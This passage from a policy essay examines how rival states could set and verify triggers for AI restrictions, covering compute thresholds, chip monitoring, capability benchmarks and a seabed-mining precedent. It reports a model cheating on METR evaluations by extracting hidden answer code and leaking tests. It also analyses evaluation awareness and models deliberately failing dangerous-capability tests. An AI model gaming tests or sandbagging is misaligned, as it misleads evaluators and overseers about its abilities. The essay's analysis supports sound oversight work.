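If the parties can revise the threshold, they are also betting on whether and how it will be revised. If training compute grows fourfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold brings the trigger forward by about 20 months. A state that was compensated for accepting a distant threshold would want to know who could make that cut.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements or gains in hardware efficiency. Under Article 97 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, after which it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model is harmless.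 These powers suit a regulator supervising companies, but rival states would be unlikely to give one body so much control over a bet between them.

Scher and colleagues give more weight to consent. Their draft creates a technical body whose director-general can change the threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially consists of just the United States and China, and each has a veto. This works for a treaty that already restricts training. But in a milestone-triggered agreement, the director-general could start the restrictions immediately by lowering the threshold below the compute used to train the largest existing model, and either country could end them thirty days later by refusing to approve the change.

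A veto over changes to the threshold also favours the late-expecting state. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold becomes less protective, so the early-expecting state will want to lower it. The late-expecting state can refuse and keep both its payment and its AI projects. Giving the early-expecting state sole control would be no better, because it could lower the threshold as soon as the other side had signed.

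Miotti and Wasil would have a yearly conference review the thresholds and eventually hand that job to an international agency, but their articles on revision contain no voting rule. Heim and Koessler think regulators should revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold. Frequent updates would keep the threshold closer to the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, but each update would reopen negotiations between the states.

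An automatic formula might suit a bet better. The parties could agree at signing to divide the threshold by three every year, so that it would fall from 10²⁶ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. Neither side could change the terms alone. If the threshold started at a hundred times the largest run, developers would reach it in about 22 months, compared with three years and four months if it stayed fixed. The parties would still have to agree on the rate, and if algorithms improved sixfold a year, the threshold would fall too slowly to keep up. They could instead measure effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk, but much harder to measure.

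### What a rival could check today

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical method for checking them. Two rival states would need such a method, and some of the tools for it already exist.

Large data centres are the easiest part to monitor because they draw a great deal of electricity and give off heat that infrared sensors can detect from a distance. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where the large ones are. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments can also track new chips from the factory. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require states to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.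 Arms control offers a precedent, since inspectors already monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities around the world.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Power use roughly indicates how heavily a data centre is being used, but on its own it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often this method raises false alarms. Cloud companies' billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, but don't cover a laboratory's own data centre or work that a customer splits between providers. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

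Even perfect knowledge of the hardware would not be enough to tell whether a model had crossed a training compute threshold. Suppose inspectors confirm that a data centre ran 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The chips performed about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of these went into training one model, it crossed a threshold of 10²⁶. If the operator divided them equally among four models, each took about 8.5 × 10²⁵ and none crossed it. The building, the chips and the electricity bill would look much the same either way. The rival would also have to trust the operator's account of how much of the work was inference and whether a model received more training elsewhere.

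Inspectors could settle much of this if they saw the training code and data. Scher and colleagues would require developers to show both before any run above 10²² FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues think reliable checks will at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Governments may resist this access for fear of revealing their technology.

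Chips that counted their own operations would be less intrusive. H100s already contain counters that do this, but the counters are meant for debugging, and the chip's owner could tamper with them through its built-in software, or firmware. Other designs put tiny locks throughout the chip or seal a separate monitoring processor in with it. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to spread it widely enough. He argues that the metering doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard in nuclear inspections.

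On that estimate, if work began in early 2027, secure metering would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. A state that expects the trigger in 2050 can wait for the metering, but one that expects the trigger in 2028 would have to rely on inspectors, billing records and power readings, even though it is the side that most needs to know when the threshold is crossed.

The parties could instead set the trigger on the size of data centres, which outsiders can check more easily. Biden's order set such a threshold for cloud companies, covering computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough connections between machines. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. But companies also build large data centres to serve their customers, so growing demand for AI could set off this trigger even if no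 one had trained a more dangerous model.

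## Capability tests as the trigger

A capability test measures what a model can do, which is a more direct indicator of danger than the amount of compute that went into it. The score reflects gains from better algorithms, post-training and extra time to work on a problem, which a compute threshold can miss.

Scores are harder to agree on than FLOP counts, though. Teams that test the same model can get very different scores if they choose different tasks, tools or time limits, whereas engineers who count FLOP from the same records by the same rule should get about the same number. Even an unambiguous condition may not be enough, because signatories may struggle to produce evidence they all trust. Finke gives this warning about relaxation conditions, and it applies to triggers too.

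The tests closest to a specific danger are also the slowest. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's suggestion to start from the ideal experiment described earlier, in which novices try to make a weapon, and work backwards to a practical test that could still justify pausing development. Karnofsky mentions one way to do this, in which a human expert plays a future model and advises novices over chat, and researchers then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Most indicators that already have published results are more general and less closely tied to any particular weapon.

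### METR's time horizon

The sample clause uses a time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of any length. The curve has the form

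> p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model has a one-in-three chance of completing an 80-hour task, and its 80 percent horizon is 10 hours. These figures describe how hard the tasks are for people, and the model usually works several times faster on the tasks it completes.

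#### A 40-hour threshold and GPT-5.6 Sol

Suppose two states agree that restrictions will begin when a model's 50 percent horizon reaches 40 hours. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The result depends on what METR does with such attempts:

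| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Would a 40-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours represents more than ten months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours represents about eighteen. Each state could defend the rule that suits it. The early-expecting state could argue that a model able to break into the test's hidden files has shown a dangerous skill. The late-expecting state could answer that exploiting a bug doesn't show that a model can do a week of engineering, and METR's standard rule supports this argument. But that rule can also hide ability, because a model that takes a shortcut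 fails the task even if it could have solved it honestly. The parties could agree to close the loophole and run the task again, which takes longer but gives a better result than any of the three rules.

They would also have to decide how to treat the intervals. GPT-5.6 Sol would set off a trigger that requires only the upper end to reach 40 hours, even when cheating counts as failure, but not one that requires the lower end to reach 40, even when METR leaves the cheating out. METR considers none of its three numbers robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

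#### Too few long tasks

A 40-hour threshold would have been hard to apply even to an honest model. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long the very long ones take people. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

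In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave roughly a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. A state that had signed an agreement in January based on odds like hers would have wanted to renegotiate by March.

Adding long tasks takes many hours of human work. Three people each attempting thirty 40-hour tasks would need 3,600 hours in total, or ninety working weeks, and METR's average uses only the successful attempts. In November 2026 METR released an update that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of the new tasks are estimates. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,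 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The human times matter a great deal to a treaty because its trigger depends on the level of a model's time horizon, whereas forecasters mostly need the doubling time, which is less sensitive to errors in them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raises them by 28 to 47 percent. The adjustment for failed attempts would move a model that METR put at 30 hours to between 38 and 44 hours, a range that includes the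 trigger's threshold.

Equal multiples of a time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the assumption that equal multiples are equally hard holds up fairly well, so the finding is more a problem for extrapolating from early progress than for setting a threshold at 40 hours. Nobody can yet be sure whether the assumption holds for tasks longer than those he studied.

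#### What the horizon leaves out

METR's main tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR has found that agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) do worse on messier work. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Two exercises in the November update test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

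Company data support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two to three hours on OpenAI's real work, well below the lowest estimate METR had published for GPT-5.6 Sol months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing.

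A state that expects advanced AI to arrive late might regard a 40-hour trigger as a false alarm if it fired while agents still failed most research tasks that take half a day. That complaint is only partly fair, because agents that fail half the time can still speed up research if people check their work, and a treaty might reasonably aim to halt development before agents become reliable.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

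ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes a model the task, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. The model got 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features OpenAI had designed.

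If two states had set a threshold of 80 percent, the same model would have passed with one harness and failed with the other. They could avoid this by naming the standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models, and the bet would then be easy to settle. But the developer will use its own harness in practice, and with that harness the model could already do what the threshold was meant to detect without triggering the restrictions. The state that expects the milestone early should therefore ask to count the best score from any harness. The state that expects it late will object that its rival could then keep trying harnesses until one produced a high enough score.

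FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has definite answers, which makes it look safer, but errors in the problems could still decide a bet. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Suppose the threshold was 90 percent and a fifth of the official answers were wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly would score 80 percent, so the trigger would not fire. If Epoch then corrected the answers, the trigger would fire without any change in the model, and the state that expected the milestone later would say that its rival had changed the test.

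Both tests also lost their usefulness quickly. The best published score on ARC-AGI-3 had been about half a percent in March 2026. The best published score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on the corrected problems in September 2026, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

Models have since moved on to unsolved problems. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to 76,000. An event like that could settle a bet unusually well, because each state can check the proof on its own computers without trusting the other. The states could still dispute how much of the work the model did when a person shares the credit. It is also an odd trigger for a treaty, because a proof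 in pure mathematics shows little about whether a model can make weapons or escape control.

### The share of AI research done by AI

If the danger is AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, the most direct indicator is how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, measured in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so a rival government would have to accept the models' assessment of their own work.

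The figure also depends on how one divides up research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pieces of work. AI leads 80 that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 20 that each take ten hours. AI then leads 80 percent of the pieces but under 29 percent of the hours. Success rates also vary by task. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

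The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR has since completed an 11-week outside investigation of Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also polled staff, and those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is hard to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast, so self-reported productivity would make a poor trigger.

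The acceleration in AI R&D might be a better trigger, and it resembles what MacAskill's panel would look for. But if two states had set the threshold at twice the old rate, METR's estimate would be just under it, and the interval would include values on both sides. Outsiders also can't check all of the reasoning. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that METR said some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version.

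Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold of this kind, for "dramatic acceleration". From her own reading of the policy and METR's report, Cotra, a well-informed outsider, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. Anthropic wrote that rule for itself, and two governments with opposite interests would presumably disagree more about whether a threshold had been crossed.

### What a low score means if the model recognises the test

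Test tasks tend to be tidier than real work, and their instructions and files often follow familiar patterns. A model can use these cues to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a problem only if the model behaves differently when tested. It might behave better during tests than afterwards, or deliberately do worse on them, for instance because its training has taught it that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions.

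This affects low scores much more than high ones. A model that solves a hard task without cheating has shown that it can, whatever it knew about the test, but a model that fails may have been unable or may not have tried.

Suppose a testing body thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Its test detects the capability 90 percent of the time if the model tries, and never detects it by mistake. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops to

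> (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models would fail on purpose. The test then misses 55 percent of them, and after a low score the probability is

> (0.3 × 0.55) / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7) ≈ 0.19

The early-expecting state would be right to find little comfort in that result, even though the test itself is very good.

Testers can look for signs that a model is failing tests on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out as it worked, and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. In GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, and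 thought a later model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release cannot settle whether a model has learned this, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Between rival states, such access might mean Chinese officials reading the private reasoning of an unreleased American model, and American officials reading that of a Chinese one.

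Another response is to shift the burden of proof to developers. Miotti and Wasil, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite on this, want developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe, so a low score would not be enough. In a bet, that would make the trigger fire by default, and a state that expects the milestone late is unlikely to accept this without a much larger payment.

### Missed triggers and false triggers

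A missed trigger occurs when models have the dangerous capability but the restrictions don't start. A false trigger occurs when the restrictions start although no model has the capability. According to Karnofsky, a common cause of missed triggers, apart from deliberate failure, is that testers don't find a capability that would appear with a different prompt, more training or better tools. A common cause of false triggers is that a model passes a test because it has memorised similar tasks. A safety buffer reduces missed triggers but causes more false ones.

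Drafters can also combine several indicators. For example, three tests might each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 percent of the time, with independent errors. The combined error rates depend on how many of the tests must flag a model to trigger the restrictions. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the pure bet in which the restrictions would benefit the early-expecting state by 60 and harm the late-expecting state by 100. For simplicity, the states test only one model. The early-expecting state thinks it is 60 percent likely to be dangerous, and the late-expecting state thinks 10 percent. The early-expecting state values the restrictions only if the model really is dangerous.

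| Tests that must agree | Missed triggers | False triggers | Highest offer | Lowest acceptable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 27.1% | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| Any two | 10.4% | 2.8% | 32.3 | 11.5 |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 18.4 | 5.2 |

With a perfect test, both states would accept any payment from 10 to 36. Requiring two of the three tests to agree comes closest to that range. If one test is enough to trigger the restrictions, the late-expecting state wants so much compensation for false alarms that hardly any payment would be acceptable to both. If all three must agree, the early-expecting state offers much less, because the restrictions would start only about half the time they should.

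The chance of a false trigger grows with the number of models tested. If the parties tested twenty harmless models, the two-test rule would have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, compared with about 2 percent if all three tests had to be positive. A treaty that covers every large model would therefore need a stricter rule than the single-model example suggests, or a second round of testing before any obligations take effect.

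The weakest assumption is that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose that a further 5 percent of dangerous models recognise all three tests and fail them on purpose. The share that escapes even the one-test rule then rises from under 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. Three similar benchmarks therefore give much less protection than they seem to, so it makes sense to combine a capability test with a different kind of measure, such as training compute or spending on data centres, which a model can't lower by underperforming.

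### What a jointly trusted test would need

Before signing, the parties would have to fix the scoring rules, including the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the treatment of cheating, and whether the point estimate or one end of the interval counts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how much these rules can matter. The computing budget is easy to overlook, but a model that runs out of tokens looks less capable than it is, so METR checks whether the model had enough to finish its tasks.

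The test must also leave room above the current best score, preferably enough to last until the state that expects the milestone later thinks the trigger might fire. No benchmark described here comes close to lasting thirty years. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using it to pace AI development. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Perplexity keeps falling as models improve, so it may remain useful for longer than a set of puzzles. But the figures are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens in the same way, and nobody knows at what perplexity a model would become dangerous.

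The tasks have to stay secret, or developers could train on them, yet each state needs to know that they are fair. Each state could write half of a large pool of tasks and publish a digital fingerprint of every task, so that nobody could alter it later. The testers would draw tasks at random from both halves, then reveal and retire them after the test. If an American model scored 80 percent on the American half and 50 percent on the Chinese half, the Chinese side might reasonably suspect that somebody had leaked the American tasks to the developer. The American side might reply that China had written harder tasks, so independent people would need to time themselves on both halves to compare their difficulty. Running the tasks can also leak them, so METR, whose own tasks are private, uses outside providers for open models only if those providers keep no data.

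The tests must cover models that companies have not released. METR's public chart leaves those out, and METR warns that the chart isn't a complete record even of public models. The version last updated in May 2026 lists GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as lacking a result. A trigger tied to the chart might therefore fail to fire because nobody had tested the relevant model. Access to unreleased models can also considerably change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. In his post on METR's study of Anthropic, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump, but the unreleased models made that hard to maintain.

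METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual terms for such access, with a confidentiality agreement and a requirement that OpenAI approve the report. METR understood the review as a check for trade secrets and changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and says the public should not treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A rival government could hardly settle a bet on those terms, because it would need a right to the result, even if it never saw the model's inner workings.

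Any test will become too easy or turn out to contain mistakes, so the agreement needs a rule for replacing it. The parties could run the same ten or twenty models on the old and new tests while both still work, and use the results to convert the threshold to the new test's scale. They should do this early, because a test that has become too easy no longer distinguishes the strongest models. The agreement also needs a rule for correcting scores. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in its calculations that had affected its published time horizons, and recent models' values fell by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would have moved a model from 45 hours to 36. If restrictions had started at 40 hours, the parties would have had to decide whether to lift them, and it would have mattered who had the authority to rule on a disputed score.

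### Joint testing between states

Governments have tested models together, but the known cases involve friendly governments. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. That November the US Commerce Department announced an international network of these institutes, with members including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, even though the testers were allies with no reason to want different scores.

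China did not join the network. In November 2026 Bessent described exchanges on evaluating models before release, but these were still only planned, which suggests that the United States and China had not yet taken part in the same exercise.

The states could start with models whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Each side would run the same tasks on its own machines and compare scores, without revealing anything about its best systems. This would show how much the scores of two honest teams differ when they follow the same written rules. If their time horizons differed by a factor of two, for example, a threshold of 40 hours could mean anything from about 28 to 57, a gap of roughly four months of progress at the recent pace. The states could then write that margin into the agreement or keep working on the test. Neither would learn much about evaluation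 awareness in newer models or about the other's unreleased systems.

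## How states can bring a trigger forward or hold it back

Two states that bet on an AI milestone, unlike two people who bet on tomorrow's weather, can change when it arrives, because their own laboratories will produce it and each government can fund, slow or redirect its laboratories.

The simplest way to delay a trigger is to stay just under the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could cut it to 9.9 × 10²⁵. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the cut gives up less than a month of growth. Staying under for longer means giving up more, since a year later the developer would otherwise have used four times as much compute. The agreement can still achieve its purpose if the indicator tracks danger well, because a state that keeps its models below the threshold is exercising the restraint its rival wanted. The threshold then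 works as a cap.

A state can also hold back the trigger by reporting a figure below the threshold after its laboratories have passed it. The risk of exposure depends on verification and, with capability tests, on whether anyone can tell a weak model from one that failed on purpose. Suppose the state would lose 100 from the restrictions and sees a 30 percent chance of exposure. Honest reporting is the better choice only if the state would lose more than 333 from exposure, including the loss from the restrictions that would then begin.

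A state can delay a trigger without lying by shifting effort to whatever the indicator leaves out. Under a compute threshold, a developer can spend on better algorithms and data, or let trained models work longer on each problem. The state that expected the milestone sooner then loses the protection it bargained for and cannot accuse anyone of a breach.

Other incentives speed development up. Restrictions on future training may leave existing models in use, so a state that sees the threshold approaching has reason to build a lead by finishing as many models as it can. A state that is already ahead might even cross the threshold on purpose, accepting limits on itself to keep its rival behind. It could cross a compute threshold even with a poor model, since the 30,000 H100s in the earlier example would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days whatever they were training.

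### When moving the trigger pays

A state has reason to move the trigger when it would gain more from doing so than it would spend. In the pure bet, the restrictions would make the late-expecting state lose 100 and the early-expecting state gain 60. The late-expecting state would therefore spend up to 100 to stop the trigger from ever firing. Delaying the loss by one year would be worth just under 5 to it, at a discount rate of 5 percent. The early-expecting state would spend up to 60 to set off a trigger that would otherwise never fire.

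The temptation to hold the trigger back grows after signing. If the restrictions would mean a loss of 100 for a state that gave the trigger a 10 percent chance, the state expected to lose 10 when it signed. Once its laboratories get close to the threshold, it expects to lose nearly 100. It received its payment at signing, so that money no longer affects its choice.

The early-expecting state should allow for this when it makes its offer. Suppose the late-expecting state can spend 20 trying to block the trigger, and that this works half the time. Trying reduces its expected loss from 100 to 70, so it will try. The early-expecting state then gets the restrictions only half as often, so the most it will offer falls from 36 to 18. The least the late-expecting state will accept also falls, from 10 to 7, so a deal is still possible. If the attempt always worked, the early-expecting state would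 offer nothing.

Paying when the trigger fires gives better incentives, but it works only for deals with a joint gain. In the earlier example, the payment of 80 leaves the state that gives up its projects 20 better off, so it has no reason to hold the trigger back and might spend up to 20 to set it off.

### Bets whose outcome one side controls

Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, worked out how large a bet can be when one side can manipulate the result. In their model, a speculator bets with an agent who will later choose between two actions. The better action depends on circumstances that only the agent will observe, so they bet instead on the action, which both can see. When they sign, they have different prior beliefs about the circumstances, and neither has private evidence about them.

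The agent could be a state that expects powerful AI to arrive late, and whose laboratories may or may not cross a threshold. Suppose AI has become powerful, so that crossing is worth 70 to that state and staying under is worth 30. It then loses 40 by holding back. If it has promised to pay its rival 50 on crossing, it will stay under, because it loses 40 but saves 50, and the rival never collects. If it has promised 30, it will cross and pay. The bet works only if the stake is no larger than what the state would lose by manipulating the outcome.

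This also limits what the two sides can gain from betting. Their combined expected gain is the stake multiplied by the gap between their probabilities. With forecasts of 60 and 10 percent and a stake of 40, that gain is 20. If holding back cost only 4, the stake could be no more than 4, and the combined expected gain no more than 2.

In the pure bet between states, the loss from the restrictions takes the place of the stake. The late-expecting state will let the trigger fire only if it would lose more than 100 by holding it back. Eliaz and Spiegler describe similar behaviour in business. A fashion retailer may order more than its customers want because it must pay its supplier a penalty if it orders too little.

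An agent can also cheat in the other direction. If the speculator has to pay when the agent acts, the agent may act just to collect the payment. A state might, for example, run a pointless training job to cross a compute threshold. When neither side knows the other's forecast, the gain they can capture from betting depends on the relative costs of cheating in the two directions. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that if the costs are equal, the parties can always capture the full gain. They could hold a sealed-bid auction for a fixed prize and split the auction revenue equally. The loser pays the winner the prize if the agent acts. Each side might end up buying the prize or paying it, so it has less to gain from misstating its forecast. As the costs become more uneven, the full gain gets harder to capture, and if cheating in either direction costs nothing, no procedure can capture all of it.

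AI is a harder case than this model, in which the speculator always sees what the agent did. A state may not know that its rival has crossed a threshold, and both states have laboratories, so both can affect when the trigger is met. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) studies bets on a game that both sides are about to play. According to a summary of their research grant on Grantome, the best bets generally become harder to achieve as manipulation costs become more uneven between the parties. That could be a problem when one state leads, since the leader can move the date of a milestone much more easily than a distant follower can.

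### The two-year rule for seabed mining

International law already contains a trigger that a single state can activate, in the annex to the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which revised the seabed-mining regime. The International Seabed Authority's 36-state Council may write mining rules when it decides that commercial mining is imminent. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can also request the rules, and the Council then has two years to adopt them. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application.

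Deciding that mining is imminent would be much like ruling on whether a milestone has been reached, but a state can make a request without any milestone. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request in June 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The resulting deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any rules in place, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–28 July 2023* (2023).

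Five days later, Nauru's ambassador told the Council that it had breached its obligation (Republic of Nauru, *Interventions in relation to Paragraph 15 of Section 1*, 2023). She insisted that the Council must consider and provisionally approve applications even without rules. But Nauru promised not to sponsor an application before the July session ended.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported that the Council replied with two decisions on 21 July. The Council would aim to adopt the rules in 2025. It also put off deciding how the two-year rule applied, but would take up the question as a priority if an application arrived before the rules were adopted.

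The Authority said it had received no application to mine by then, according to The Financial Express' *UN watchdog delays deep sea mining* (2023), so it had nothing to approve. NORI said it preferred to apply once the rules were in place (RNZ, 2023). An application might have been hard to stop. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. NORI may have held back because investors would put little value on a permit that many governments disputed.

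The Authority has been drafting the rules since 2014, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, and it missed the 2025 target as well. In March 2026 its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted them finished by the end of the year. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes this partly to President Trump's push to mine outside the international framework. The Council again failed to finish the rules in July, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration* (2026). Blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that more than 45 countries supported a moratorium by the end of the 2026 session.

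The Metals Company had meanwhile turned to the United States, which is not a member of the Authority. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company's American subsidiary applied in January 2026 to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from an earlier 25,000. The area partly overlaps with those that NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, are exploring under contracts with the Authority. In November the company expected an American decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* says the decision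 concerns certification of the application.

The Council asked its technical commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations, and NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains that the tribunal's seabed chamber issued provisional orders on 18 July 2026 without settling the dispute. Two days later the Council gave NORI a five-year extension of its exploration contract, PINA reported. Nauru had asked five years earlier for rules that would let mining begin, but its company still had permission only to explore. Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, says NORI will still pay Nauru's government if the American affiliate mines.

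Nauru's request shows how easily a party can set off a trigger that depends on a declaration, since nothing about mining had to change first. Yet the request had little effect. The deadline probably sped up the work, and Nauru itself acknowledged significant progress over the two years. But the request only obliged the Council to finish a negotiation, and members who disliked the likely result could keep negotiating. MacAskill's plan would have the same weakness, because it leaves the substantive rules to a convention after the trigger. States that want to avoid this would have to agree on the restrictions in full before signing.

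Delay helped the opponents of mining, because companies cannot mine under the treaty until the Council approves a plan. In an AI agreement, delay would instead help developers, who could build freely until the restrictions began. A state that expected the milestone early and set off the trigger could be left waiting, as Nauru was.

### The race to a distant threshold

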